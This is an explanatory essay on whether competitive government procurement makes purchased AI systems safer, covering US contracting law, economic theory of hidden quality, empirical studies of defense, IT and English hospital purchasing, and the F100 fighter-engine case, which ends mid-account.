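# Does competitive procurement improve the safety of AI systems bought by governments?

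## How governments buy, and what safety means in a contract

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Governments get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way, because companies build most of it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. It also cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the most influential new models in 2024.

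Governments sometimes have companies compete for a contract and sometimes choose one without a competition. US law favors competition, and the usual reasons are lower prices and honest dealing. No study has yet directly measured whether competition also makes the delivered AI system safer and its vendor easier to hold to account. The nearest evidence comes from statistical work on public contracts, histories of fighter engines, hospital software and cloud services, and governments' AI purchases since 2017. Most of this evidence is American, so it may not apply to governments that buy under other rules.

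### One purchase, from requirement to oversight

Suppose a federal benefits agency receives a million claim files a year and wants software that flags the incomplete ones. GAO divides such a purchase into three phases: before the contract award, the award itself, and after it.

An agency first states what it needs. Staff then look at what the market offers, choose a type of contract and write the solicitation, the document that invites offers. Safety requirements that aren't set at this stage are mostly left out of the purchase. An agency that wants software to misjudge no more than one file in two hundred, and to do no worse on handwritten files than on typed ones, must write down those requirements and the test that will check them. That takes people who know how such software fails, and agencies are short of them. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed named limited access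 to data scientists, engineers and other experts as a problem in buying AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, one AI project team struggled to write useful criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked such experts.

Vendors then submit offers by one of two main routes. With sealed bids, the agency opens the bids in public and the lowest-priced qualified bidder wins. With competitive proposals, the agency can negotiate and may pay more for a better product, a principle called "best value". Agencies usually buy software this way. Under either route, the agency has to judge offers by the criteria it announced, so a vendor that has spent heavily on a protection the solicitation left out gets no credit for it, even though the expense is included in its price.

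The winner becomes the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government and may build other companies' products into its own. This matters in AI because the firm that sells the claims software may be using someone else's language model, and the agency has a contract only with the firm.

A losing vendor may file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the terms or award of a government contract, but a claimant whose file the software misreads has no such right. The vendor can file with the agency, GAO or a federal court, and the protest can delay the purchase during the review.

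After awarding a contract, officials check what the vendor delivers, pay for it, and eventually renew the contract or close it out. This is quick for a desk, but an AI system can become less reliable after delivery, even if the contract stays the same, because the vendor updates the model or because the files it processes start to differ from those it was trained on. Federal guidance directs agencies to oversee AI systems once they are in use, but only encourages them to test a product before they buy it.

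### The Competition in Contracting Act and its exceptions

The law behind most of this is the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, though Congress had required advertised purchases as early as 1809. *Competition in Federal Contracting*, a 2015 legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, describes a cycle since 1809 in which wars loosen the rules, complaints of profiteering follow, and Congress sometimes tightens the rules again.

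The act requires full and open competition, which means that every qualified vendor may submit an offer. To qualify, a vendor must have enough money or be able to get it, a satisfactory record of past work and business ethics, and the skills and equipment for the job. These requirements apply to the company, which can meet them all and still sell a poor product. Because the standard only requires that qualified vendors be allowed to bid, a purchase that draws a single offer can still satisfy it. The drafters considered requiring "maximum competition" but decided against it, partly because they thought more competition would bring diminishing returns at some point.

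An agency may award a contract without full and open competition in seven situations: (1) only one responsible source can meet the need; (2) the need is so urgent that waiting would seriously injure the government; (3) the award would preserve a critical supplier or research capability, or secure an expert for a lawsuit; (4) an international agreement dictates the source; (5) a statute dictates the source; (6) disclosing the need would compromise national security; or (7) the head of the agency personally decides that the public interest requires it. In the last case, the agency head must notify Congress at least 30 days before the award. Neither poor planning nor funds that expire at the end of the year justify skipping competition. A contract awarded to one vendor without competition, normally with a written justification, is called a sole-source award.

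For AI, the single-source exception deserves the most attention. It is broader in defense law than in civilian law. The Pentagon may use it when only "a limited number of responsible sources" can do the job, according to the current statutory text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Use of Procedures Other Than Competitive Procedures*. Under both defense and civilian law, it can also cover follow-on contracts for a major or highly specialized system if changing vendors would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that competition would not recover. Economists call the underlying condition lock-in, where changing vendors costs so much that the buyer's threat to leave is weak. An agency that has drifted into lock-in can use the exception to justify not holding a competition.

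The Federal Acquisition Regulation used to state that patents, secret processes or limited rights in data may leave an agency with only one possible supplier, but that their mere existence does not justify skipping competition. Schwabe's *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and new rules, shows that the 2025 rewrite cut this passage. The practical effect may be small because the statute has not changed. Still, the passage would have applied directly to nearly every advanced AI model, since these models involve secret processes and restricted data.

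To make a sole-source award, the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign the contract) normally has to write a justification with at least twelve elements. These include a description of the purchase, the legal exception, the vendor's unique qualifications or other reason for using the exception, the market research, a finding that the price is fair and reasonable, and a list of other companies that wrote to express interest. The officer must also state what the agency might do to remove barriers to competition next time. The justification does not have to include test results or a statement about safety, although the officer could include either under the vendor's qualifications. The agency must publish the justification within 14 days of the award, or 30 in urgent cases, unless publication would endanger national security.

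How much scrutiny the justification gets depends on the value of the contract, and the Pentagon's thresholds have recently risen sharply. Until December 2025, the defense statute required a second official, the agency's advocate for competition, to approve any sole-source contract above $500,000. That threshold is now $10 million. The most senior procurement official must approve only contracts above $500 million, up from $75 million. Civilian agencies have not followed. Under rules proposed in June 2026, their contracting officers could approve sole-source awards alone only up to $900,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). A $5 million sole-source AI contract would therefore need one signature at the Pentagon and at least two at the benefits agency.

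These details are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchases, much of which is being revised. Agencies began using a shortened text in 2025 through temporary deviations. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) has since announced the first of three releases of proposed rules that would make the changes permanent.

### Orders and other transaction agreements

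Federal agencies do much of their buying by placing orders under existing umbrella contracts. An agency, or the government as a whole, signs such a contract with one or more vendors and leaves quantities and dates open. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, keeps a large catalogue of these contracts, the Federal Supply Schedule, with approved vendors and prices already settled.

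The Competition in Contracting Act applies to the umbrella contract, not to each order. When several vendors hold the same umbrella contract, a 1994 law requires the agency to give them "a fair opportunity" to compete for orders above a small amount, which is a looser requirement than full and open competition. An order can therefore count as competitive because the vendor qualified for the umbrella contract, even if it did so long before anyone thought of the task.

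Orders under existing contracts are fast, whereas VA leaders report that a contract under the normal rules can take two years to award. But agencies that use them have less control over the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, wanted AI to help draft plans that protect towns from future disasters. Officials used an existing contract to meet their deadlines, then found that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award.

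The other transaction agreement, often used for prototypes, falls further outside the standard US federal purchasing rules. Congress has given certain agencies, above all the Defense Department, the power to use it. The reasoning is that nobody can price an invention in advance, and that the companies best placed to invent are often unwilling to take on the government's accounting and paperwork. Neither the 1984 act nor, for the most part, the FAR applies. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), a commentary on the latest defense law, notes that the parties can bargain over nearly everything, including who owns the data and the intellectual property. This freedom could improve safety if a careful buyer wrote in test rights that no catalogue contract contains, or weaken it if a hurried buyer left out protections that the FAR would have supplied by default. GAO has found that these agreements carry a risk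 of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department used them with four leading AI companies, with a ceiling of $200 million each.

A contest for a small early agreement can also decide who gets a much larger contract. If the Pentagon picks a company through an open call for commercial products, it may then give that company the production contract without a second contest. The bidders therefore compete when the buyer knows least about how the product behaves in use. Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the latest defense law extends this option from "innovative" commercial products to all commercial products, though the Pentagon must still meet its justification requirements.

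### Three things called competition

People who argue about competition in procurement often mean different things by the word.

One form of competition takes place before the award, when the agency compares offers. This gives the agency bargaining power until it signs the contract.

An agency also has bargaining power if a rival stays available after the award. The agency may split the work between two companies or keep a second one able to take over. Federal law allows this, calling it dual sourcing, and an agency head may even exclude a particular company from a competition to build up or preserve an alternative. This bargaining power lasts as long as the contract does, and most defects come to light during that time.

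A market has many suppliers when many firms could sell the product, whatever purchasing method the agency uses. A single agency has little influence over the number of such firms.

Any of the three can exist without the others. The benefits agency might choose among six bidders, then spend ten years storing its case notes in the winner's format until no one else could take over. Or it might pick two vendors without a contest and send next year's files to whichever made fewer mistakes. If only three companies in the world make the product, a contest can be legally full and open and still give the agency little choice. A study that counts bids measures only the contest before the award, so it cannot show whether a standing rival keeps a vendor careful.

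### What a safe AI system means to a buyer

"Safe", like "competition", has more than one meaning. Product safety means that the system works as needed without causing harm through error, failure or weak security. The claims software is safe in this sense if it reads the files correctly, keeps working when demand is high and does not leak medical records to an intruder.

Use restrictions are limits a vendor sets, by contract or in the model itself, on what its customer may do with the system. An AI company might sell the agency its model on condition that nobody uses it to track claimants' movements, or might train the model to refuse to help with such tracking. By contrast, an "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, whatever the vendor's own policy.

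Competition may improve product safety, including accuracy, while weakening restrictions on use. Agencies generally want software that works, so if they can observe product safety, they can choose the vendor that offers more of it. But a use restriction looks like a missing feature to the agency, even when it protects other people, and an agency with several vendors to choose from can pick the one with the fewest conditions. Whether losing those restrictions makes anyone less safe depends on how good the law is and whether courts and legislators enforce it. People disagree about that, and a purchasing office is not well placed to settle it.

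Product safety includes both measurable and hidden quality. Measurable quality is what a contract can specify and a buyer can check, such as an error rate on a fixed test. Hidden quality is what a contract cannot fully specify or a buyer cannot check before harm occurs. For the claims software, the share of a thousand sample files that it reads correctly is measurable. Its behavior on a form that Congress has not yet created is hidden, as is a security flaw that no one has found. A better test makes some hidden quality measurable, but if a vendor learns to pass the test without improving the product, some of that quality becomes hidden again.

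### Why theory gives two answers

When vendors compete for a contract, they answer the same questions, so the buyer can compare weak bids with strong ones and learn what is possible and what it costs. Competition also makes it harder for officials to favor a friend, and it gives a vendor that might lose the next contract some reason to behave well during this one. The Congressional Research Service lists several of these arguments for competition. It also lists the counterarguments that competition takes time and money and can replace a known supplier with a newcomer that turns out to be unable to do the job.

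The economic theory on the other side is more pointed. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled a contractor who can put effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves an amount *c(e)*. It also damages quality by *b(e)*, in ways the contract could not spell out. From society's point of view the effort should stop where the extra saving, minus the extra damage, just covers the extra trouble of making it:

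*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

The contractor keeps the saving but does not bear the harm, so it cuts costs until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. The size of the error depends on *b′*, the harm done by each further saving. Where *b′* is near zero, as with paper clips, contracting out works well.

Their paper compared private contractors with government employees, using prisons as the main example. It did not compare ways of choosing a contractor, and they acknowledged that competition might limit the cuts to quality. Applying the argument to bidding takes only a small extension, because a company that plans to cut hidden quality expects lower costs, so it can bid less and win more often.

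*Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995), by Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent, raises a similar worry about which vendors a contest selects. When the buyer cannot see quality and better products cost more to make, the seller who can bid lowest is likely to have the worst product. This is adverse selection, in which a contest attracts and chooses vendors who are worse in ways the buyer cannot see. Manelli and Vincent show that when quality matters enough to the buyer, an auction is worse than naming a price a good seller would accept and offering it to vendors one at a time until one takes it. A bad vendor may take it too, but the buyer then gets something like an average product, whereas an auction favors the worst.

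Both arguments give reason to expect that competition will make government software less safe when much of the quality is hidden and price decides the winner, but neither proves it. Some large studies of past contracts found worse performance when there were more bidders, and others did not.

In an invented example, two vendors offer the claims software. Vendor A asks $10.0 million, and its product will cause $0.5 million of harm through wrong decisions and leaked files. Vendor B asks $9.0 million, and its product will cause $3.0 million of harm. The real cost of each purchase is the price plus the harm.

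| How the agency buys | Vendor | Price | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest on price alone | B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Sole-source award to A | A | 11.2 | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| Contest that measures and scores the harm | A | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Without a rival, A charges 1.2 more than it would have bid, but the agency still does better than in the price-only contest. The advantage is small, and if A had asked for more than 11.5, the price-only contest would have been the better deal. The advantage also depends on the official picking A. A sole-source award to B costs at least 12.0 in total, and probably more, since B would have no rival either. An official who knows enough to pick A knows something about the harm, and that knowledge might be usable in the scoring. But a good reputation or years of reliable work can be real evidence and still be hard to turn into points that hold up in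 a bid protest.

The scored contest is clearly better, even if the scoring is imperfect. If the agency counts only a fraction *w* of the true harm, A wins whenever 10.0 + 0.5*w* is less than 9.0 + 3.0*w*, which means whenever *w* is above 0.4. The contest fails when the worse vendor can game the measure. Suppose B tunes its product to the test so that its harm appears to be 1.4, while the agency measures A's harm correctly. B then wins with a score of 10.4 against A's 10.5, and the public still bears the full harm of 3.0.

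The government could also make the vendor pay for the harm. B would then have to bid 12.0 to break even and A 10.5, so A would win a contest on price alone. This works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the software, and the vendor has the money to pay.

The table favors the scored contest by holding A's bid at 10.0. If A knows that B will score 12.0, it can raise its bid to just under 11.5 and still win, which brings the total back to nearly 12.0. The agency would get a safer system but pay almost everything the safety was worth. A third vendor as safe as A, bidding 10.3, would prevent this because A could then ask no more than 10.3. Another bidder like B would not hold A's price down.

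## What large studies of defense, IT and hospital purchasing found

Economic theory predicts that competition causes problems when price decides the winner and much of the quality is hidden. This is hard to test on real contracts because agencies are more likely to invite bids for off-the-shelf products, so comparing contested and uncontested contracts would partly compare easy purchases with hard ones. Researchers need a case in which some contracts drew more bidders for a reason unrelated to the work, and a Pentagon advertising rule provides one.

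### The $25,000 line

Since 2001, US agencies have had to advertise most contracts that they expect to cost more than $25,000 on a government website, known for many years as FedBizOpps. For smaller contracts, officials can instead post a notice on a board at the office. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used this threshold to study what happens when more firms hear about a contract. They collected about 86,000 Defense Department contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000, from fiscal years 2015 to 2019. These were ordinary purchases, with computer equipment and software among the most common. The average contract was planned to last 54 days and drew 3.5 offers, and one in four drew only one offer.

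The researchers compared contracts just below $25,000 with contracts just above it, an approach called a regression discontinuity design. A $24,000 contract and a $26,000 contract are much alike, except that the rule covers only the larger one. If an outcome jumps at $25,000 while everything else changes smoothly, the rule probably caused the jump.

Two things could bias the comparison. Officials who dislike advertising can lower an estimate to $24,900 to avoid it. The data also record the price the government agreed to pay, not the official's earlier estimate, so a contract estimated at $26,000 may appear at $24,500 because advertising brought in a lower bid. Carril and colleagues estimated the size of both effects. The extra contracts just under $25,000 came to about 12 percent of the number they would normally expect there. Their results barely changed when they corrected for both problems,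 or when they excluded the contracts closest to $25,000.

Agencies advertised about 30 percent of contracts on the website just below the line and about 50 percent just above it. Because the rule affected only about one contract in five, the researchers scaled up the jumps at the line to estimate the effect of advertising itself. Advertising a contract drew roughly 60 percent more bids and lowered its price by 6 percent on average, or $1,456 for a contract at the line. But it also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely, according to the paper's introduction.

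Those last two figures must be percentage points, although the introduction's wording suggests smaller, relative changes. Roughly one contract in ten in the sample runs over budget, so a relative rise of 7 percent would bring the number of overruns per hundred contracts from 10 to only 10.7. Crossing the line raises the share with overruns by 1.35 points, even though it changes the advertising of only a fifth of contracts. If that fifth accounts for the whole rise, the effect on each advertised contract is 1.35 ÷ 0.2, or nearly 7 points. Advertising therefore raised the chance of an overrun from about one in ten to about one in six. The paper's more detailed estimates, for firms that won more than one contract, are 7.6 points for overruns and 5.0 for delays.

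The evidence that more contracts went wrong is good, but it is less clear how much money and time the government lost. The average overrun and the average delay also increased, but by amounts that the data can't reliably separate from zero.

### Which firms win, and what they win

Advertising also changed who won the contracts. Winners of advertised contracts were 14 percent less likely to be small businesses, although helping small businesses is one of the rule's stated aims. They were also 60 percent farther from the buying office.

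More bidding could lead to worse work by bringing in worse firms or by making the same firms do worse, since a firm that has bid very low has less room to absorb unexpected problems. To tell these apart, the researchers compared different contracts won by the same firm. In this comparison, the extra risk of an overrun shrank from 7.6 points to 2.2, and the extra risk of a delay went from 5.0 points to slightly below zero. Neither remaining effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The same firms did face more competition, with about two additional offers on each advertised contract, but they didn't perform noticeably worse.

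Carril and colleagues call this strong evidence of adverse selection, and that is the likelier explanation. But the 2.2 figure has a standard error of 2.9, so the data don't quite rule out a within-firm effect as large as the original 7.6.

Nearly all the increase in overruns and delays came from complex purchases. The researchers ranked the complexity of product categories by how often and how far small contracts in each one ran over budget. Fuel, lumber and medical supplies ranked as simple, while medical services, housekeeping, building operations and internet services ranked as complex. When the researchers split the contracts into four groups by complexity, only the most complex quarter showed a clear increase in overruns and delays. Services did worse than goods for the same reason. Fuel oil is easy to specify, so a low bid from an unfamiliar vendor is a good deal. With a cleaning contract,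 the buyer may learn only after work begins which rooms the vendor thought the price included.

Prices fell more for services too, by 7.8 percent against 5 percent for goods. So for the purchases that are hardest to describe, extra bidders save the most money at signing and cost the most afterwards. Software can be easy or hard to describe. Buying a thousand copies of a standard program is similar to buying fuel oil, while buying a system that reads benefit claims is closer to the cleaning contract.

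To estimate the role of selection, the researchers modeled the whole process. An official decides whether to advertise a contract, the firms that hear about it decide whether to prepare a bid, the lowest bid wins, and the winner's costs may then rise or fall unexpectedly. The model separates firms the office would have invited anyway from outsiders who bid only when it advertises. Outsiders bid about 1 percent less, have almost no entry costs, and have noticeably larger overruns. The researchers estimate that outsiders winning contracts accounts for 77 percent of the extra overruns. They attribute the rest to a pattern among all firms, in which those with the lowest cost estimates tend to have the largest overruns.

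In the model, no firm deliberately does worse work to save money, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the harm comes from the kind of cost cutting that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the wrong firms are winning, an agency can screen them out at the start by testing the product or checking the vendor's record. If any firm would cut corners under enough price pressure, screening won't help much and someone has to monitor the work.

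Contracting officers did little screening in these purchases. The lowest acceptable quote nearly always won, and officers told the researchers that they had little discretion to call a quote unacceptable unless the firm had blatantly ignored the specifications or been barred by the government. The Pentagon considers past performance only for offers above $250,000. The study therefore tests competition on price alone. It can't show whether competition that also scores quality would have the same problem, though the researchers suggest that counting past performance might undo some of the harm. They also mention a price floor, which would stop the cheapest suppliers from winning with very low bids.

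### What a better advertising rule would save

The government ultimately pays the price at signing plus the overrun. In the model, advertising a purchase lowers that total for simple products and raises it for complex ones. Carril and colleagues therefore simulated a rule requiring agencies to advertise nearly every purchase of the simplest goods, and a smaller share as purchases became more complex.

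Compared with never advertising, the current $25,000 rule lowers final prices by 0.94 percent, and the tailored rule lowers them by 2.39 percent. The researchers estimate that the difference is worth about $104 million a year, assuming the result holds for all the Pentagon's competed stand-alone contracts up to $250,000. That is a large extrapolation, because they estimated the model on contracts of $10,000 to $40,000.

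The study also simulated letting officials decide whether to advertise each purchase. For purchases of medium complexity, this worked better than advertising all of them or none. It did worse for very simple and very complex purchases, because officials cared far more about the price at signing than about the final bill. An expected price cut of 10 percent made an official 3.7 percentage points more likely to advertise, while an expected 10 percent rise in overruns made an official only 0.4 points less likely to. Officials also favored local vendors, and would accept a price about 4.6 percent higher to raise the chance that one would win by 10 percentage points.

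One possible reason for the lopsided weighting is that in some agencies, different people award and manage a contract. An official who never deals with the vendor again has little reason to worry about how it performs six months into the contract. That official would have even less reason to worry about harm to people outside the agency, such as someone whose claim is wrongly rejected.

### Why so many federal IT contracts have one bidder

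Every contract in that sample was open to competition, even if only one firm replied. The data can therefore be used to compare narrow competition with wide competition, but they exclude purchases made without competition. In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller (2021) studied 17,123 federal IT and telecommunications contracts, most of which agencies awarded without competition. The contracts date from fiscal years 2004 to 2015, and each was worth at least $150,000 at signing and less than $1 million with every option included. Together they cost the government $6.2 billion.

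| How the agency bought | Contracts | Share with one bid |
|---|---|---|
| Full and open competition | 5,030 | 35% |
| Contest reserved for small businesses | 2,534 | 27% |
| No contest, because of a statute or international agreement | 3,376 | 99% |
| No contest, by the agency's own choice | 6,183 | 100% |

Overall, about 12,000 of the contracts, or 70 percent, had one bid. Even among those awarded through full and open competition, more than a third did. A contract's listing as competed is therefore a poor guide to whether the agency had more than one bid to compare.

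When agencies chose on their own not to hold a contest, the reason was a patent, a copyright or a brand in 64 percent of cases, a follow-on contract in 6 percent and urgency in 5 percent. Kang and Miller also found 11 of the written justifications, which gave about three paragraphs of reasons on average. Officials sometimes acknowledged in them that other vendors sold something similar. In a 2012 justification for buying medical imaging software for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the official acknowledged this but said that only the chosen brand had the right server technology. People outside the agency could not easily tell whether it needed that technology or just preferred it.

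Kang and Miller's explanation is that seeking a second bidder usually wasn't worth the effort. They found little sign of laziness or corruption.

In the model, a low-cost seller can do the average job for about $361,000, and a high-cost seller needs about $41,000 more. The official can't tell which kind a seller is, but can offer a choice between a fixed price and a payment that depends on how the job turns out. Low-cost sellers choose the fixed price and high-cost sellers don't, so the official learns which kind each seller is and can pay the low-cost ones less. An official who bargains this way gets much of the benefit of competition from a single seller.

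Sellers are also much alike. In the model, 94 percent are low-cost, so the first one an official calls probably is too. A second seller saves money only if the first is high-cost and the second is low-cost, so the expected saving is roughly 0.06 × 0.94 × $41,000, or about $2,300. Finding one more bidder costs the agency about $1,700 in time and effort. On many contracts the search would not pay for itself.

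The model also predicts that if agencies ran sealed-bid auctions instead of negotiating, the average number of bids would rise from 1.6 to 4.3, because an official who can't negotiate needs rival bidders to bring the price down. If half of all sellers were high-cost, the average under negotiation would rise to 6.5. These predictions depend heavily on the estimated gap between the two kinds of seller, and that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly $31,000.

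These findings are about price. In the model, sellers differ in their costs but not in how well their products work. The estimated cost to an official of opening a purchase to other bidders, about $60 a contract, combines paperwork, favoritism and worries about quality that a contract can't specify. Officials may have seen little danger in an unfamiliar vendor's software, or they may have had no way to detect it.

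Across the 6,981 contracts that Kang and Miller analyzed most closely, price increases from changes in the work averaged about $6,000. They were about $4,700 smaller where the agency had invited bids, a difference in the opposite direction from the Pentagon study's result. But the contracts put out to bid were also shorter and more often for off-the-shelf products, so competition may have had nothing to do with the difference.

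### Italian public works, defense mergers and the last week of September

Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello's *Publicity Requirements in Public Procurement* (2014) examines a similar rule in Italy, which required authorities to publicize larger contracts more widely. As at the Pentagon, more firms bid and prices fell, and delays did not become more common.

Carril and colleagues suggest two differences that might explain this. First, most of the Italian contracts did not go to the lowest bidder. The authorities set aside the highest and lowest bids, averaged the rest, and chose a bid close to that average, so a firm that bid far too low, by mistake or on purpose, couldn't win. Second, the Italian contests already had many bidders. Publicity raised the number from about 36 to about 39, compared with an increase from 3.5 to nearly 6 at the Pentagon. An agency that already gets three dozen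 bids has probably heard from most of the risky vendors before it advertises.

Coviello and Mariniello got similar results in a small set of contracts that did go to the lowest bidder, which weakens the idea that throwing out the lowest bids helped by removing underpriced winners. The two countries differed in both respects at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

Mergers reduced the number of major US defense prime contractors from 50 to six between 1993 and 2000. Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018) examined whether the Pentagon gets worse results in industries that a few firms dominate, in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies within Industrial Sectors*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They looked at Defense Department contracts from 2007 to 2016 and checked whether each one exceeded its cost ceiling or was terminated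 early by the government.

Contracts in more concentrated markets broke their ceilings less often when the economy was divided into 79 broad sectors, but more often when it was divided into 886 narrow industries. Hunter and colleagues think both results may be real, since big firms can be more efficient, while a firm without close rivals faces less competitive pressure. Among competed contracts, only those with a single offer had fewer ceiling breaches. As in the Pentagon advertising study, having many bidders didn't keep costs down after signing.

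The CSIS report gives contradictory findings on terminations. Its executive summary links competition to more terminations on one page and to fewer on the next. Terminations are hard to interpret in any case. An agency that ends few contracts may have good vendors, or it may be locked in with no alternative. Hunter and colleagues raise the second possibility. The whole study also rests on correlations. Firms may merge in industries where the work is already hard or already going well, and the study has no rule like the $25,000 line to help separate those conditions from the effects of consolidation.

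The CSIS report also found that differences between the agencies and offices doing the buying explained much of the variation in how contracts turned out. This result was unexpected, and it may be the more useful one. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) studied a related factor, the timing of purchases, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* US agencies generally lose money that they haven't committed by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, and the paper found that they spend nearly five times as much in the last week as in an average week. In official ratings of $130 billion in federal IT projects, those bought in the rush scored substantially worse. The Justice Department, which could carry unused IT money into later years, had no such drop in ratings at the end of the year.

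Kang and Miller found that agencies with heavier workloads drew fewer bids on their contracts, which complicates every comparison between contested and uncontested purchases. If overworked offices also write worse requirements and check deliveries less carefully, contracts with few bids will look bad for reasons that have little to do with the number of bids. Requiring such an office to run a wider contest would add to its workload by giving it more offers to read.

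None of these studies measured whether software was safe. A system delivered on time and on budget counts as a success even if it leaks medical records. Budget performance is somewhat linked to quality. In *Rules versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2022), Carril found that IT contracts with cost overruns and delays also tended to get lower official ratings, which are based on measures such as the share of time a system is running. But that kind of quality is measurable, and the main concern in the theory is hidden quality.

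The evidence on large contracts is also limited. The Pentagon advertising study covers only contracts up to $40,000, and Kang and Miller's covers only those up to $1 million and excludes orders under umbrella contracts. The CSIS data have no such cap, but they can't be used to separate cause from coincidence. A contract the size of the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements gets more lawyers, more testing and a more careful choice of vendor, but it is also far harder to specify, so it isn't clear whether the small-contract results would overstate or understate the effect of competition at that size.

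### English hospitals and heart attacks

Hospital studies come closer to measuring safety, because researchers can count deaths. England's National Health Service (NHS), which pays for most care out of taxes, has also tried competition between hospitals twice, under different rules.

In 1991 the British government split the National Health Service into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities and some family doctors got budgets to buy care, and hospitals had to compete for their business, partly on price. The push for competition faded later in the decade, and the Labour government elected in 1997 moved away from it. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, in years when the government encouraged competition and in years when it didn't. They measured quality by deaths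 among emergency heart attack patients.

Where hospitals faced more competition, more of these patients died, but waiting times got shorter. Buyers could see prices and waiting lists, but nobody published each hospital's death rate. Propper and her colleagues concluded that hospitals had let unseen quality slip in order to improve what buyers could see. This is about as close as real evidence gets to the theory of hidden quality. The effect may not have been large, since an earlier paper on the same reform, by Propper, Burgess and Katherine Green in 2004, found only a small harmful effect.

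The second attempt began in 2006. Patients who needed planned treatment could now use published information to choose among several hospitals. The government paid a fixed national price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price and had to attract patients in other ways.

Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, studied 162 hospitals before and after England's 2006 reform promoting hospital competition. Death rates fell more at hospitals with more potential competition. Patients there also went home sooner, and the hospitals spent no more money. Zack Cooper and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, found that the death rate from heart attacks fell faster by about 0.3 percentage points a year in areas where competition was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between areas.

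The result reversed once hospitals could no longer compete on price, even though the country and the illness were the same. But the two periods differed in more than the pricing rule. The government had also started publishing information about quality, and NHS spending had risen quickly.

The findings also met fierce criticism. In *No Evidence That Patient Choice in the NHS Saves Lives* (2011), Allyson Pollock and colleagues objected that people having a heart attack don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. The reform gave choice to patients who needed planned operations, so it is unclear why it would affect emergency deaths. Geography may also explain some of the results, since hospitals with many rivals nearby are mostly in cities, where new heart treatments may have arrived sooner.

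Researchers on the other side replied that because emergency patients don't choose their hospital, a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones, so heart attack care can serve as a measure of how well the whole hospital is run. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen, 2015) used new data to address the worry about geography. Governments avoid closing hospitals in districts where they expect a tight election, so some areas have more hospitals for political rather than medical reasons. Hospitals in those areas were better managed, and more of their heart attack patients survived.

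Later studies of the patients who actually got the choice had mixed results. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (2016), in *Free to Choose?*, found that after the reform, heart bypass patients paid more attention to a hospital's death rate when they chose, and mortality fell modestly. But Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital Competition and Quality for Non-Emergency Patients in the English NHS*, found no effect on bypass surgery and more emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements where the reform had increased competition. Matthew Skellern (2017), in *The Hospital as a Multi-Product Firm*, used patients' own reports of how much better they felt after hip, knee, hernia and varicose vein operations, and also found that competition made results worse.

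One possible explanation is that a fixed price encourages a hospital to attract patients only if the price more than covers the cost of treating them. A hospital that loses money on each hip replacement has no reason to want more of them, and having rivals nearby makes it easier to let those patients go elsewhere. If this is right, fixing the price helps only if the buyer sets it high enough, and a buyer who can't see quality will have trouble knowing how high that is.

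Patients also judge a hospital every day, and if enough of them or their doctors notice that something has gone wrong, later patients can go elsewhere. But an agency that buys claims software may be locked into it for years, and its claimants can't choose a different agency.

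## Fighter engines and tankers, with rivals after the award and before it

In the late 1970s the US Air Force was similarly stuck with one supplier. Its new fighters, the twin-engine F-15 and the single-engine F-16, both used the F100 engine, which only Pratt & Whitney made. The engine had dangerous defects. Pratt had beaten General Electric (GE) for the work in 1970, but after the award no other company had an engine ready to replace the F100. The Air Force eventually paid GE to develop a competing engine and split its yearly orders between the two companies.

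### What went wrong with the F100

The F100 did what the Air Force had asked. It produced eight pounds of thrust for each pound of weight, up from about four in the best earlier fighter engines. Pratt's engineers warned early on that the engine would be expensive to maintain. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a case study for the research organization RAND, Camm (1993) reports that Air Force officials told the engineers not to worry about that yet.

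Pilots then ran into stall-stagnations, in which a disturbance in the airflow chokes the engine and the pilot has to shut it down and restart it in flight. F-15 crews had 223 of these by July 1977, according to *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987). An F-15 can land on its other engine, but an F-16 pilot who fails to restart must glide to an emergency landing or eject. Turbines also broke apart, sometimes throwing blades through the aircraft's body. Mechanics looked inside 557 engines with a flexible viewing tube and rejected 23 percent of them.

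Throttle movements caused much of the damage. Each time a pilot goes from idle to full power and back, the metal heats and cools, and eventually it cracks. The design allowed for 1,765 of these cycles over the engine's life. Pilots were delighted with the new aircraft and practiced harder maneuvers, which put the engines on course for 10,360 cycles.

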